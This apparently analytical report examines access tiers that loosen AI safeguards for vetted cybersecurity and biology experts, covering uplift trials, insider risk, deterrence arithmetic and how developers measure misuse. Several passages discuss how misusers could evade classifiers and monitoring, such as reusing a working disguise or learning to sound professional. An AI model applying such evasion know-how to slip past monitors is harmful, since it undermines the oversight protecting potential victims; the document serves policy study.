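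Uplift was much larger for work at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices answered difficult questions or did programming tasks related to biosecurity, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with models also did better than experts without AI on three of the four sets of questions that the experts had answered.

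One explanation for the contrast is that a model can't teach somebody to work with their hands, but that seems to be only part of it. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the conversations from the laboratory trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a new trial might find more uplift.

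These studies also suggest that a course could teach people to get more out of models. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often did better than novices using models, so the novices were not getting the best out of them. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A course that taught those skills would help dishonest students as much as honest ones.

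But the trials provide only weak support for this. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience in biology changed how much people gained, though they could check this for only one task and nearly all participants were beginners. Knowing how to ask may also be becoming less useful. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models performed much worse on badly written requests than newer models do.

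The evidence on cybersecurity is thinner. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes 41 participants in a hacking contest, only three of whom counted as experts, so it cannot show much about how experts differ from novices. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) follows one IT professional who was new to such contests. It concludes that AI may let beginners take part at a strategic level earlier and shorten part of their apprenticeship. Neither study can be used to estimate how much more damage a trained attacker could do with a model.

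All the biology figures compare models with the internet. Anthropic uses the same baseline in its trials because the internet is the easiest alternative to get. For an access tier, the better comparison is with the models people can use without joining. Those models already help with a lot of work, so the tier should provide less uplift than AI as a whole, except on tasks the public models refuse.

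### Do experts need the model less?

One argument for giving experts access is that it adds little risk, because they could do most of the dangerous work without a model. If so, it would hardly matter that a test teaches skills or selects skilled people.

A model can raise an expert's chance of completing an attack more than a novice's, even though the expert needs less help with each step, because many serious attacks require someone to get a long series of steps right. Suppose an attack has ten independent steps, all of which must succeed. In this invented example, a model raises a novice's chance of success at each step from 50% to 60%, and an expert's from 90% to 95%.

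| | Chance per step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Novice without a model | 50% | 0.1% |
| Novice with a model | 60% | 0.6% |
| Expert without a model | 90% | 35% |
| Expert with a model | 95% | 60% |

At each step, the model helps the expert only half as much as the novice. Yet it raises the expert's chance of completing the attack by 25 percentage points and the novice's by only half a point. Researchers who reported the ratio would find that the novice's chance had risen sixfold and the expert's less than twofold, and might conclude that novices are the main concern. Chan and colleagues make a similar distinction for states and other well-resourced groups. These groups may gain less in relative terms because they are already capable, but even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms.

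The few experiments with people who have some expertise don't support the idea that such people gain nothing. Chan and colleagues cite an OpenAI evaluation of GPT-4 with 100 participants, which found at most a mild uplift that could have been due to chance. Accuracy rose more for the 50 experts (0.88 points out of 10) than for the 50 students (0.25 points). GPT-4 is now an old model, and the difference between the groups may be noise.

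Newer models help more. Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran a trial in which PhD-level biologists wrote virology protocols. *RSP Evaluations*, an online summary of the results, reports an average score of 0.27 for the control group and 0.68 for the group that used Mythos Preview as an agent. Protocols written with Mythos Preview contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those written with the older Opus 4.6. These biologists therefore had a lot to gain from the model, but protocols with four critical failures are unlikely to work as written, and producing what a protocol describes is much harder than writing it.

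In June 2026, Anthropic stated that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups that intend harm. The company still judged that the model fell short of its threshold for help with new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though it was less sure than with earlier models. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, reports that Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the next version and based this mostly on human testers' findings that the model lacked strategic judgement and expert-level ideas.

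A commenter on *LLMs Didn't Help Novices Build Viruses*, an online essay, supposes that one person in a million would want to kill millions of people if given the chance. That rate gives 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among 200,000 Americans with a biology PhD. Each dangerous expert would then have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as each dangerous novice for the two groups to pose the same total risk.

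In the ten-step example, experts with a model are only about 100 times as likely as novices to succeed, so novices would be the larger risk. With twenty such steps, experts would be almost 10,000 times as likely to succeed, so they would be the larger risk. The argument therefore depends on how hard the attack is, and it matters less for a tier that mainly admits professionals, because most of the 300 novices would never get in. A developer that runs such a tier needs to know how much its models help people who are already skilled, but very few trials have measured that.

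### Harm by a qualified insider

Passing a test of skill is not evidence that a person means well. In 2010, the US Department of Justice concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins had spent years working on anthrax vaccines. He died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the finding. In a 2011 review, the National Research Council concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from.

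If the Department of Justice was right about Ivins, the attacker would have excelled on any exam in handling dangerous bacteria. His employer, publications and professional contacts would also have looked ideal on an application for access to a biology model.

The Ivins case cannot show how often qualified people cause such harm, and the great majority of microbiologists never do. But people like him are a particular problem for access tiers. Chan and colleagues consider insiders a distinct risk because they can get around verification, authorisation and monitoring, which makes a model's own safeguards less effective. A developer that loosens those safeguards for certified experts is trusting the experts to have good intentions.

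### Overconfidence

The compulsory skid courses in the Nordic countries either had no effect on crash risk or increased it. Similarly, Williams and colleagues cite several studies in which young people who took courses in advanced driving manoeuvres crashed more than comparable drivers who had not. The effect was strongest among young men. Even racing drivers have worse crash records on ordinary roads than other people of the same age and sex who drive the same distance.

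Overconfidence is a plausible explanation, but Williams and colleagues admit the cause is not entirely clear. Young drivers may also create opportunities to show their friends what they have learned. The comparison with racing drivers is weaker still, because people who choose to race probably enjoyed taking risks before their training.

In an access tier, overconfidence would mostly cause inadvertent misuse. A newly certified tester might let a model run a scan without first reading the list of targets, or take on a power company's control systems after studying only office networks. Practice with the model may correct overconfidence better than an exam does. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, people who used models came to see them as less helpful over the weeks, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

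The developer's staff could also trust a certificate too much. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 applicants are malicious. Honest applicants have an 80% chance of passing the exam, but malicious ones have a 95% chance because each criminal group sends its most skilled member. About 1.2% of those who pass would then be malicious, compared with 1% of all applicants. If staff look less closely at alerts about certified users, they would be giving less scrutiny to a group that is slightly riskier than applicants overall.

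This is only arithmetic, and real reviewers may be well aware of the problem. The developer could test this by giving reviewers identical alerts, with and without a certificate on the user's file, and checking whether they investigate certified users less often.

### When minor benefits outweigh serious harm

A test that prevents many incidents can still do more harm than good if it makes a few serious ones more likely. Suppose a course, like Test B, prevents 50 minor incidents a year, such as accidental scans of a stranger's machines. Suppose also that ten of the people who take it are planning a serious attack, and that the course raises each one's chance of success from 10% to 20%.

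The expected number of serious harms rises from 10 × 0.1 = 1 to 10 × 0.2 = 2. The total number of incidents still falls by 49, so a developer that only counts incidents would consider the course a success. But if a serious harm is *R* times as bad as a minor incident, the course does net damage when

*R* × 1 > 50.

The course therefore does more harm than good if a serious harm is more than 50 times as bad as a minor one. Locking a hospital's files is surely more than 50 times as bad as a scan nobody notices, so on these numbers the course should not go ahead.

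More generally, if a course prevents *m* minor incidents and raises the chance of success of *n* deliberate misusers from *q*₀ to *q*₁, the break-even point is

*R* = *m* / (*n* × (*q*₁ − *q*₀)).

The result is very sensitive to numbers that developers don't know.

| Deliberate misusers who take the course | Their chance of success | Extra serious harms | Break-even *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% → 20% | 1 | 50 |
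| 2 | 10% → 20% | 0.2 | 250 |
| 10 | 10% → 11% | 0.1 | 500 |
| 2 | 10% → 11% | 0.02 | 2,500 |

In an attack with ten steps, the overall chance of success doubles from 10% to 20% if the chance at each step rises from about 79% to 85%, so one course could plausibly make that difference. But many attackers could learn the same techniques elsewhere, and a gang can recruit somebody who already has a certificate. Most testers also get certified because their jobs require it. The access requirement makes a person more dangerous only if they would not otherwise have studied, so this effect of Anthropic's current rules is probably small.

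An exam at the end of the course could offset the damage by keeping some of the ten out. If the course doubles each person's chance of success, the exam must exclude half of them to bring the expected number of serious harms back to 1. This assumes that those who fail don't use another model and that they were as dangerous as those who pass. An exam in attack techniques would tend to fail the least capable attackers, so it would probably have to exclude more than half.

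A developer couldn't expect to detect the damage either. If a serious harm is 1,000 times as bad as a minor incident, the course does more harm than good once it raises the misusers' chance of success from 10% to just over 10.5%. Williams and colleagues calculate that a trial needs 6,200 drivers per group to detect a fall in crash rates from 20% to 18%. By the same method, detecting a rise in success rates from 10% to 10.5% would require around 58,000 people per group, all attempting something comparable to an attack.

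Leaving the techniques out is much easier. A course that taught only lessons about permission could still prevent most of the 50 minor incidents while leaving the ten attackers' chances at about 10%, because those lessons do not help anyone break into a hospital.

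## Identity checks, monitoring and the threat of losing access

Suppose a developer introduces a course on permission on the same day as passport checks and closer monitoring, and incidents fall from 190 to 100 a year. The course may have caused the fall. But users also know that the developer now has their names and can cut them off, and this accountability effect could have caused the same fall even if nobody learned anything.

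A developer can hardly run a competence test without checking identity, because it needs to know that a certificate belongs to the applicant. Anthropic therefore asks for evidence in the same name as the person or organisation it is verifying. To act on misuse later, a developer also needs records of what users did and a contract that lets it remove them. These measures can be used without a test, as they are in Defense Access. But because tests are rarely used without them, comparing certified users with the general public mixes the effect of the test with the effect of accountability.

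### What users agree to

Under OpenAI's terms for organisations, giving false information in the application is a material breach of the contract, and so is failing to report a change. The customer may give access only to its own staff who need it, and may not share or sell it without written consent. It is responsible for everything that happens under its approved accounts, and must tell OpenAI immediately if it suspects anyone has used them for an unapproved purpose. These terms appear in English on *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*, an Albanian version of OpenAI's application form that still uses the programme's old name.

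OpenAI can suspend or end access without a refund whenever it considers this necessary for safety, and can also go to court. If a customer breaks the terms and a third party claims damages, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, without the usual limits on liability. Government bodies are exempt from this duty if the law forbids them to accept it.

Anthropic's terms are similar. Its *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an approval email from September, limits approval to the uses the applicant described. Anthropic monitors these uses and can narrow or revoke the approval if the activity goes beyond them. Members must normally allow data retention and human review of automated safety flags. Some organisations are exempt from data retention for internal work, so Anthropic does not monitor all users equally closely.

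Certified and uncertified users are bound by the same terms, including unlimited liability. That liability should worry an established testing firm, which has assets and a reputation to lose, but it means little to a criminal gang whose front company has no money.

### When misuse pays

A user who weighs the consequences will misuse a model if

*b* > *p* × *L*,

where *b* is the gain from misuse, *p* is the chance of getting caught and *L* is the resulting loss.

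Suppose a consultant is tempted to use a model to break into a client's mail server. The break-in is worth 100 to him, and he has a 5% chance of getting caught and losing access worth 1,000. His expected loss is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, which is less than the 100 he would gain, so he has an incentive to do it. If he would also lose a certification worth 2,000, his expected loss rises to 0.05 × 3,000 = 150, which is more than he would gain.

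The consultant is equally skilled and honest in both cases. But a researcher who compared certified with uncertified users would see less misuse among the certified ones, and might conclude that the course was the cause.

The 2,000 has to be something he can still lose, such as future fees from clients who insist on certified testers. The months he spent studying do not count, because he cannot get them back by behaving well. If the certificate's issuer never hears about the misuse, or never withdraws the certificate, *L* stays at 1,000. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to promise in its terms to inform the issuer.

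Effort does deter misuse if he would have to repeat it to regain access. Suppose the developer lets removed users apply again. If reapplying takes an hour of paperwork, worth 50 to him, he loses only 50 by getting caught. If he must pass a new exam that takes study time worth 600 to him, he loses 600. But *L* cannot rise above 1,000 this way, because he would give up his access if regaining it took more effort than it was worth. With a permanent ban, he would lose the full 1,000 without any exam, provided the identity check stops him from coming back under another name.

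The developer may not need to require the certificate either. If the consultant already holds one for his job, he stands to lose 2,000 whether or not it counted towards his access. The developer only needs to know who he is and be able to report him to an issuer that will act on the report.

Threats probably work best against opportunistic misuse, because people like the consultant have careers to protect. A gang member with a false identity has much less to lose. A careless tester doesn't weigh gains against losses, because she doesn't know she is probing a stranger's machines. Her employer might check her target list more carefully, though, if it has to pay for her mistakes.

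### The chance of getting caught

Misuse is no longer worthwhile once *p* exceeds *b* / *L*. For the consultant, that threshold is 10% if he can lose only his access and about 3.3% if he can also lose his certificate. But if the course he took for the certificate also taught him to cover his tracks, *p* might fall from 5% to 3%. His expected loss would then be 0.03 × 3,000 = 90, which is less than he would gain from misuse.

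It is reasonable to worry that skill lowers *p*, though how much it does so in practice is unknown. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying and restricting the use of AI models. Fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial products, but Ansari considers them ready only against users of low to medium capability.

Monitoring works much better against misuse that takes many requests. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, an essay from the time of Claude 2 and GPT-4, proposes identity checks, automated monitoring, human review of the most suspicious requests, bans and referral to the police. It doesn't include a competence test. If a monitor has a 5% chance of catching each request and someone needs 100 requests to build a biological weapon, the chance of catching them before they finish is

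1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

This assumes that each request has an independent chance of being caught. An attacker who finds a disguise that works once may be able to reuse it for every request. If the chance of catching each request falls to 0.1%, the chance of catching at least one in 100 is only 9.5%.

Opportunistic misuse may take only a few requests, which keeps *p* low, and it may also look like ordinary work. In a tier that permits exploits, monitoring can show that someone is breaking into a mail server, but often not whether the owner agreed. The developer may learn of the misuse only when the victim complains. Stored records and a verified name would then help it find the person responsible.

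### Real names in South Korea

Evidence on what identification does by itself has to come from outside AI. In July 2007, South Korea began requiring users of its largest websites to verify their identity before posting. They could still use a pseudonym in public, but the authorities could trace it. The rule didn't teach users to argue more politely, so any change in their behaviour is unlikely to come from greater competence.

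*Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (Cho and Kim, 2012) compared posts on two political forums in the 60 days before and after the change, and in the same periods a year earlier. The table gives the share of posts that contained swear words.

| | 2007, before | 2007, after | 2006, first period | 2006, second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum with pseudonyms | 5.16% | 3.71% | 5.95% | 6.68% |
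| Forum that already showed real names | 4.66% | 4.71% | 6.88% | 5.17% |

Swearing on the forum with pseudonyms fell by 1.45 percentage points in 2007, after rising by 0.73 points in the same season of 2006, which suggests that the rule reduced swearing by about 2.2 points. Cho and Kim conclude that the rule worked there but changed little on the other forum, whose users were already identifiable.

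But the same calculation gives an increase of about 1.8 points on the second forum, where the rule should have had hardly any effect. Ordinary differences between years may therefore be almost as large as the apparent benefit on the first forum.

It is also unclear how much the rule changed *p*. According to Cho and Kim, most large Korean sites already verified users at sign-up, and existing members had to do nothing new. If the rule deterred these members, it may have done so mainly by reminding them that the authorities could find them. The same people also did not necessarily become more polite. The most frequent posters as a group swore less after the change, but when Cho and Kim followed individuals who had sworn before it, the frequent posters among them became more likely to swear again.

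Other Korean studies are less favourable. According to Poynter (2012), the country's communications regulator found that the rule had reduced malicious comments by only 0.9% (possibly percentage points). Cho and Kwon (2015), in *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming*, examined 13,219 comments on 26 news sites during the 2012 election campaign. By then the government had announced the end of the rule, and only five of the sites still verified users. On those five, 18.1% of comments were abusive, compared with 11.5% on the others.

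The greater abuse on the verified sites doesn't show that verification makes people ruder. The sites had chosen whether to keep verifying, and people who commented ten times or more wrote 48% of the comments on the verified sites but only 21% on the rest. Cho and Kwon still found more abuse on the verified sites after matching users by how much they wrote, but they could not match them by temperament or political views.

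Of the comments from people who had logged in with a social media account, 10.7% were abusive, compared with 17.0% of other comments. These users had chosen to let readers see their profiles, so they may have been more polite to begin with. Another plausible explanation is that people care more about what their peers see than about what a website operator has on file. If so, a tester may worry more about the opinion of colleagues than about a letter from an AI company.

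Requiring identification also had drawbacks. The number of comments on the portal Daum dropped after the rule took effect, according to *The Implementation and Effects of Real Name Verification Policy on Internet*. In 2011, hackers stole the names, phone numbers and email addresses of about 35 million users of two popular sites, according to Index on Censorship's *South Korea plans to scrap real name system* (2011). The Constitutional Court overturned the general rule in 2012. In 2021 it overturned a separate rule for election periods, partly because that rule violated anonymous free speech (Election Judgments, *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns*, 2021). An AI developer's records could be even more attractive to thieves, since they may show which security teams are testing which systems and what flaws those teams have found.

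### Warnings to people who buy attacks

Police warnings about cybercrime are a closer parallel to the misuse of AI models. Websites known as *booters* sell denial-of-service attacks, often for $10 to $20 a month. These attacks flood a target with traffic until it goes offline. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning people in the UK who searched for such services that the attacks were illegal.

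*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used decoy servers to record attacks around the world. It compared trends in the UK and the US, with both countries' attack numbers set to 100 in June 2016. During 2017, the slope of the trend was 3.2 in the UK and 5.3 in the US. While the adverts ran, the slope fell to −0.1 in the UK but rose to 6.8 in the US. Collier and colleagues think the campaign discouraged new customers and stopped the growth in attacks for seven or eight months.

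The adverts may not explain the whole effect. A British court sentenced a man over a major booter in the month the campaign began, and attacks on the UK were about 20% lower for three weeks afterwards. British police were also visiting potential offenders at home and inviting them to workshops.

Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, tested seven later campaigns in six European countries. They used a difference-in-differences design, as Rozema did for the bar exam, comparing each country with similar ones that had no adverts. Five campaigns had no clear effect. Attacks fell by 36.1% during the one in Portugal, but rose by 29.6% during one in the Netherlands. Moneva and Leukfeldt suggest that the home visits may explain why the British campaign seemed to work better. Unlike an advert, a visit shows people that the police know who they are.

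The study could also have missed a real effect, because it counted attacks on targets in each country, while the adverts shown in a country reached only the attackers there. In data from one booter, 48% of attacks on Dutch targets came from the Netherlands. If that share is typical, adverts that stopped a fifth of attacks from the Netherlands would reduce attacks on Dutch targets by only about 10%.

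If the British adverts worked, they may have done so by teaching people the rules rather than by making them fear getting caught. Collier and colleagues argue that the adverts undermined a common belief among customers that such attacks are harmless and practically legal, which would be closer to the learning effect. When Dutch police tried out different adverts, messages about letting down one's friends attracted more engagement than threats of punishment, according to Moneva, Leukfeldt and Klijnsoon. This fits Sutherland's view that ethics training works partly through reputation and shame, though people who clicked on an advert did not necessarily give up crime.

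This evidence suggests that identification and warnings reduce misconduct only sometimes. It probably understates what an access tier could achieve, because the Korean commenters and the people searching for booters had little to lose unless the authorities prosecuted them, whereas an AI developer can revoke a user's access the same day.

### Whether to add a test

Relying on accountability alone is much less of a burden on applicants than requiring an exam that takes months of study. It also turns away fewer harmless people, because most of them have a passport but many lack a certificate. OpenAI's programme mainly uses this approach.

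How much a test could add depends on which incidents accountability fails to prevent. Suppose that, in the example with 10,000 applicants, accountability halves every kind of incident, reducing the total from 190 to 95. Test B, the course that everyone eventually passes, would then prevent 25 incidents instead of 50. But if the careless users' incidents are all accidents, which the threat of losing access does little to prevent, the course would still prevent about 50.

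A developer should therefore start with identity checks and monitoring, which it needs anyway to run a test or remove anyone, and then look at the remaining incidents. If most are accidents, a short course on permission is worth adding. If most come from front companies, the money would be better spent checking who owns the applicants. In either case, requiring a certificate in penetration testing seems hard to justify as a deterrent.

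To deter opportunistic misuse, a developer could instead ask certificate issuers to expel people whom it has removed for serious violations. This would raise *L* without requiring another exam, but it would also make the developer's mistakes more harmful to honest users. If a tester has a 1% chance each year of wrongful removal, her expected loss is 10 when only her access is at stake, but 30 when her certificate is at stake too. Both companies' terms let them remove users at their own discretion, so an issuer should hear the tester's side before expelling her.

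## Measuring misuse when refused applicants are not observed

Whether a course is worth adding depends on which incidents still occur despite identity checks and monitoring, but a developer never has a complete list of them. It has automated alerts, findings from staff who read some conversations, a count of closed accounts, and reports from victims or the police. Any of these can rise or fall while misuse stays the same. The developer also cannot observe what refused applicants would have done with access.

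### Four imperfect counts

An *automated flag* is an alert from a classifier, a program that scores conversations for signs of misuse. Flagging takes little effort and covers every monitored conversation, but the classifier uses only the text. It would probably flag both the consultant who breaks into a client's mail server and a tester whose client had asked for the break-in. It would probably miss the careless tester, because a request to scan a list of addresses looks routine.

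*Human-reviewed violations* are flagged conversations that staff have read and judged to break the rules. Review removes many false alarms, but it can't find misuse that the classifier missed. Reviewers can also mistake a criminal for a professional. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who claimed to have earned bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted. A reviewer who read only the bounty reports might have taken them for honest work.

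Even a large review can leave gaps. Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons were off for eleven months, until April 2026, on the platforms where it collects human feedback on its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had access to these platforms. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so the lack of flags was not evidence of good conduct.

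Anthropic later had a model search all the messages people had sent. It flagged 1,197 conversations, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises, in which people try to get harmful answers. Staff read the other 62 and a random 30 from red-teaming, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk.

That is reassuring about the 62, but less so about the red-teaming. If the 30 sampled conversations came from the 378 flagged ones, the sample would have had about a 5% chance of missing all the real misuse even if 34 of the 378 contained it. Misuse would also be easiest to hide in red-teaming, and Anthropic admits that a malicious person could probably have got hired for such a role.

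*Account bans* measure the developer's decisions rather than incidents. One person with ten accounts can be banned ten times, and people who are never caught aren't counted. A developer can also narrow or withdraw a firm's special access without closing its account, so a count of bans may miss the cases that matter for an access tier.

Reports of *incidents confirmed outside the platform* come from victims, police or other companies. This measure doesn't depend on the developer's classifier, and it is the only one of the four that can include what refused applicants do with other companies' models. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had obtained an API key through a flaw and used models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work.

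But many victims never notice an attack, and those who do can rarely tell which model the attacker used. In July 2026, Microsoft described how attackers were using hotel Wi-Fi to infect guests' devices. Anthropic could link the same method to a Russian espionage group because it had the group's conversations with Claude. An investigator without those records could have confirmed the attack but could not have traced it to a model or a tier.

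The account recorded in a misuse case may also belong to a victim. One attacker used a company's stolen API key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. If that company had been a certified member of an access tier, a simple count of misusers would have included it.

### Why flags can fall when misuse does not

Misuse is rare, so even an accurate classifier mostly flags honest users. Suppose a developer has 200,000 users, of whom 0.1%, or 200, misuse the model. Its classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 190 misusers and 1,998 honest users, so only about 9% of the flagged users are misusers.

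Now suppose everyone takes a course that teaches honest users to describe their work more clearly, for example by naming the client and attaching the permission. The course halves the number of false flags without changing anyone's conduct. The last column of the table shows a different course, which halves the number of misusers but doesn't change how honest users write.

| | No course | Clearer requests | Half as many misusers |
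|---|---|---|---|
| Misusers | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Misusers flagged | 190 | 190 | 95 |
| Honest users flagged | 1,998 | 999 | 1,999 |
| All flagged users | 2,188 | 1,189 | 2,094 |
| Change in flags | | −46% | −4% |

A developer that chose between the two courses by counting flags would pick the one that prevents no misuse. That course reduces flags by 46%, while the one that prevents half the misuse reduces them by only 4%.

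Reading every flagged conversation would solve this problem, since reviewers would confirm 190 misusers after the first course and 95 after the second. But if the first course also taught misusers to sound professional, so that the classifier caught only half of them, reviewers would confirm 100 of the 200 misusers after that course.

To notice this, the developer would have to look for misuse among users the classifier did not flag. Before the course, 10 of the 197,812 unflagged users are misusers, so reviewers would have to check almost 20,000 randomly chosen users to find one on average. The developer could work more efficiently by concentrating on users who make many sensitive requests, or by having staff pose as misusers who have taken the course and measuring how often the classifier flags them.

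### Published figures on bans and misuse

Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. In January, it had reported 1.45 million bans for the previous half-year (Anthropic, 2026).

| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
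| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold, but this doesn't show that misuse did. Anthropic may have had more users, caught a larger share of violations, or faced more people who open accounts in bulk. The totals also include accounts banned for breaking the terms of service or for being used in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve. Anthropic doesn't break the totals down by reason or access tier, so they can't be used to compare certified users with anyone else.

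Appeals give only a very wide range for how many accounts Anthropic bans by mistake, because users appealed only about 3.5% of bans. If none of the other bans were mistakes, Anthropic wrongly banned about 42,000 accounts in the first half of 2026. If appeals against the other bans would have succeeded at the same rate, it wrongly banned about 1.2 million. The true number is probably much nearer 42,000, because someone who has lost one of a hundred fake accounts has little reason to appeal.

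A second figure comes from Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public. Customers whose use broke the company's rules accounted for an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). The share of users who misuse the models may be different, because a few large customers can account for a lot of revenue. A customer may also break a rule once and spend the rest of its money on ordinary work.

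*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It sorts them by harm and mentions which models the attackers used. Only one operation, a case of illicit *distillation* (training one model on another's answers), involved Fable or the Mythos models.

Mythos, which only vetted users could get, and Fable, which was open to everyone, both had clean records, so the record of Mythos does not show that vetting prevented misuse. Anthropic points to the safeguards on both models, and the models were also newer than most of those in the cases. Anthropic chose cases that were notable or new rather than typical, so they can't be used to estimate a misuse rate for any model. The cases also appear to leave out the contractors who used Mythos Preview outside their work, perhaps because unauthorised access is not one of the seven kinds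 of harm that Anthropic covers.

### Comparing misuse across tiers

Even if a developer published its figures by tier, the tiers would not be directly comparable, partly because each permits different conduct. Writing an exploit for an authorised test is ordinary work under Red Team Access but exceeds what Defense Access permits. If a firm moves from Defense Access to Red Team Access and keeps doing this work, the work no longer counts as a violation.

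Monitoring also differs between tiers. OpenAI normally screens cybersecurity requests with safeguards that sit outside the model and can block them. Daybreak Blue removes those safeguards, as OpenAI explained in August, so fewer blocks in Blue than on the public model are not evidence of better conduct. The developer may also monitor the top tier more closely. The safeguards for GPT-6 Cyber include more frequent check-ins with OpenAI when someone requests high-risk work (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*). If 1% of users in each of two tiers misuse the model, and monitoring finds half of them in one tier and 90% in the other, the better-monitored tier will appear to have almost twice as much misuse.

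Monitoring can also change within a tier. In late October, OpenAI told Blue members that it would start using data from their personal accounts at the end of November, including to strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse. After complaints, its safety lead told Johnson that members could still opt out of model training and that OpenAI wanted the data for safety. If the data helps OpenAI catch more misuse, Blue members will seem to behave worse from December.

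Account security also affects the count. In Anthropic's developer console, Red Team Access works only if API keys are turned off, while Defense Access allows keys that last up to seven days. A thief therefore could not have used a single stolen key for three weeks in either tier. Red Team members might have fewer incidents than other customers for this reason, even if their certificates made no difference.

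Approved users also make more sensitive requests, since that is why they applied. In this invented example, the tier looks much worse than the public model by one measure and much better by another.

| | Public model | Access tier |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Sensitive requests in a year | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Incidents in a year | 100 | 10 |
| Incidents per 1,000 users | 1 | 10 |
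| Incidents per 100,000 sensitive requests | 100 | 5 |

A developer should publish both rates because they measure different things. It can use the rate per user to estimate how many incidents to expect if it admits another thousand similar people. The rate per sensitive request comes closer to measuring how careful people are when they do risky work, but it can fall without anyone becoming more careful. If testers start sending twice as many requests for the same jobs, the rate halves even though they scan just as many strangers' machines.

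OpenAI's system could make the second rate easier to calculate. According to OpenAI's help article, approval alone doesn't reduce refusals, and users have to switch Daybreak on for a request. The company can therefore count misuse among the requests that used the special access. These will be more sensitive than the same person's other requests, because people have most reason to switch Daybreak on when they expect a refusal.

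The developer should also use one definition of harm in every tier, such as "gaining access to a system without its owner's permission". That definition includes the consultant's break-in whatever the tier, and excludes authorised exploits. The developer can separately count violations of a tier's own rules, such as serving clients without the second approval that Anthropic requires.

Reviewers should apply the definition without knowing the user's tier, certificates or test score, because someone who trusts certificates may excuse a certified user's odd request. They still need to see whether the client gave permission. Reviewers will sometimes be able to guess the tier anyway, since a conversation full of working exploits probably comes from a tier that allows them. The developer could reduce this problem by comparing only tasks that both tiers permit, such as checking whether a reported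 flaw is real.

To deal with unequal monitoring, the developer could run the same classifier over stored conversations from every tier and have reviewers read a random sample from each. Anthropic's search of the contractors' messages shows that a developer can do this with very many conversations, at least where it has kept them.

### What refused applicants would have done

Better counts of misuse within a tier still leave out the people who failed the test. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) called this *The Selective Labels Problem*. In their main example, a judge decides whether to release a defendant on bail before trial. Only released defendants can fail to turn up in court, so nobody learns whether those kept in jail would have turned up. Likewise, only people with access to a tier can misuse it, so the outcome Y(1, *k*) is missing for everyone the developer refuses.

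Assuming that refused applicants would have behaved like admitted ones can understate how much misuse a test keeps out of the tier. In the example with 10,000 applicants, Test A admits 7,400 people, who have an incident rate of 1.24%. At that rate, the 2,600 who failed would have caused about 32 incidents in the tier. They would actually have caused 98, so the estimate is about two thirds too low.

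Matching people on their records helps but may not be enough. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of bail decisions in New York City, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) stressed that judges see things missing from the data, such as how a defendant behaves in court. So if a judge released one defendant and jailed another with the same record, the two may differ in risk.

The same could happen with access tiers. Suppose two small testing firms each send the required certificates and a redacted report. The reviewer admits one but refuses the other because its client reference sounds rehearsed. If the file records only the documents, the two firms look identical to a researcher, who will underestimate the refused firm's risk if the reviewer's suspicion was right. It is hard to find out whether it was, because the refused firm never had access to misuse.

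Lenders have had this problem for much longer. A bank knows whether its borrowers repay but not whether rejected applicants would have. If it builds its next scoring formula only from data on people it approved, the formula may work badly for the kind of people it turned down. Trying to estimate these missing outcomes is called *reject inference*.

Some lenders assume that rejected applicants would have repaid at the same rate as approved applicants with similar scores, which has the same weakness as matching on documents. Others check credit bureau records to see whether people they rejected repaid loans from someone else. This is better evidence, but the other loan may have been smaller or more expensive, and there is still no repayment record for people whom every lender refused. A lender can also approve a few applicants it would normally reject and see whether they repay. The next section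 discusses experiments of this kind.

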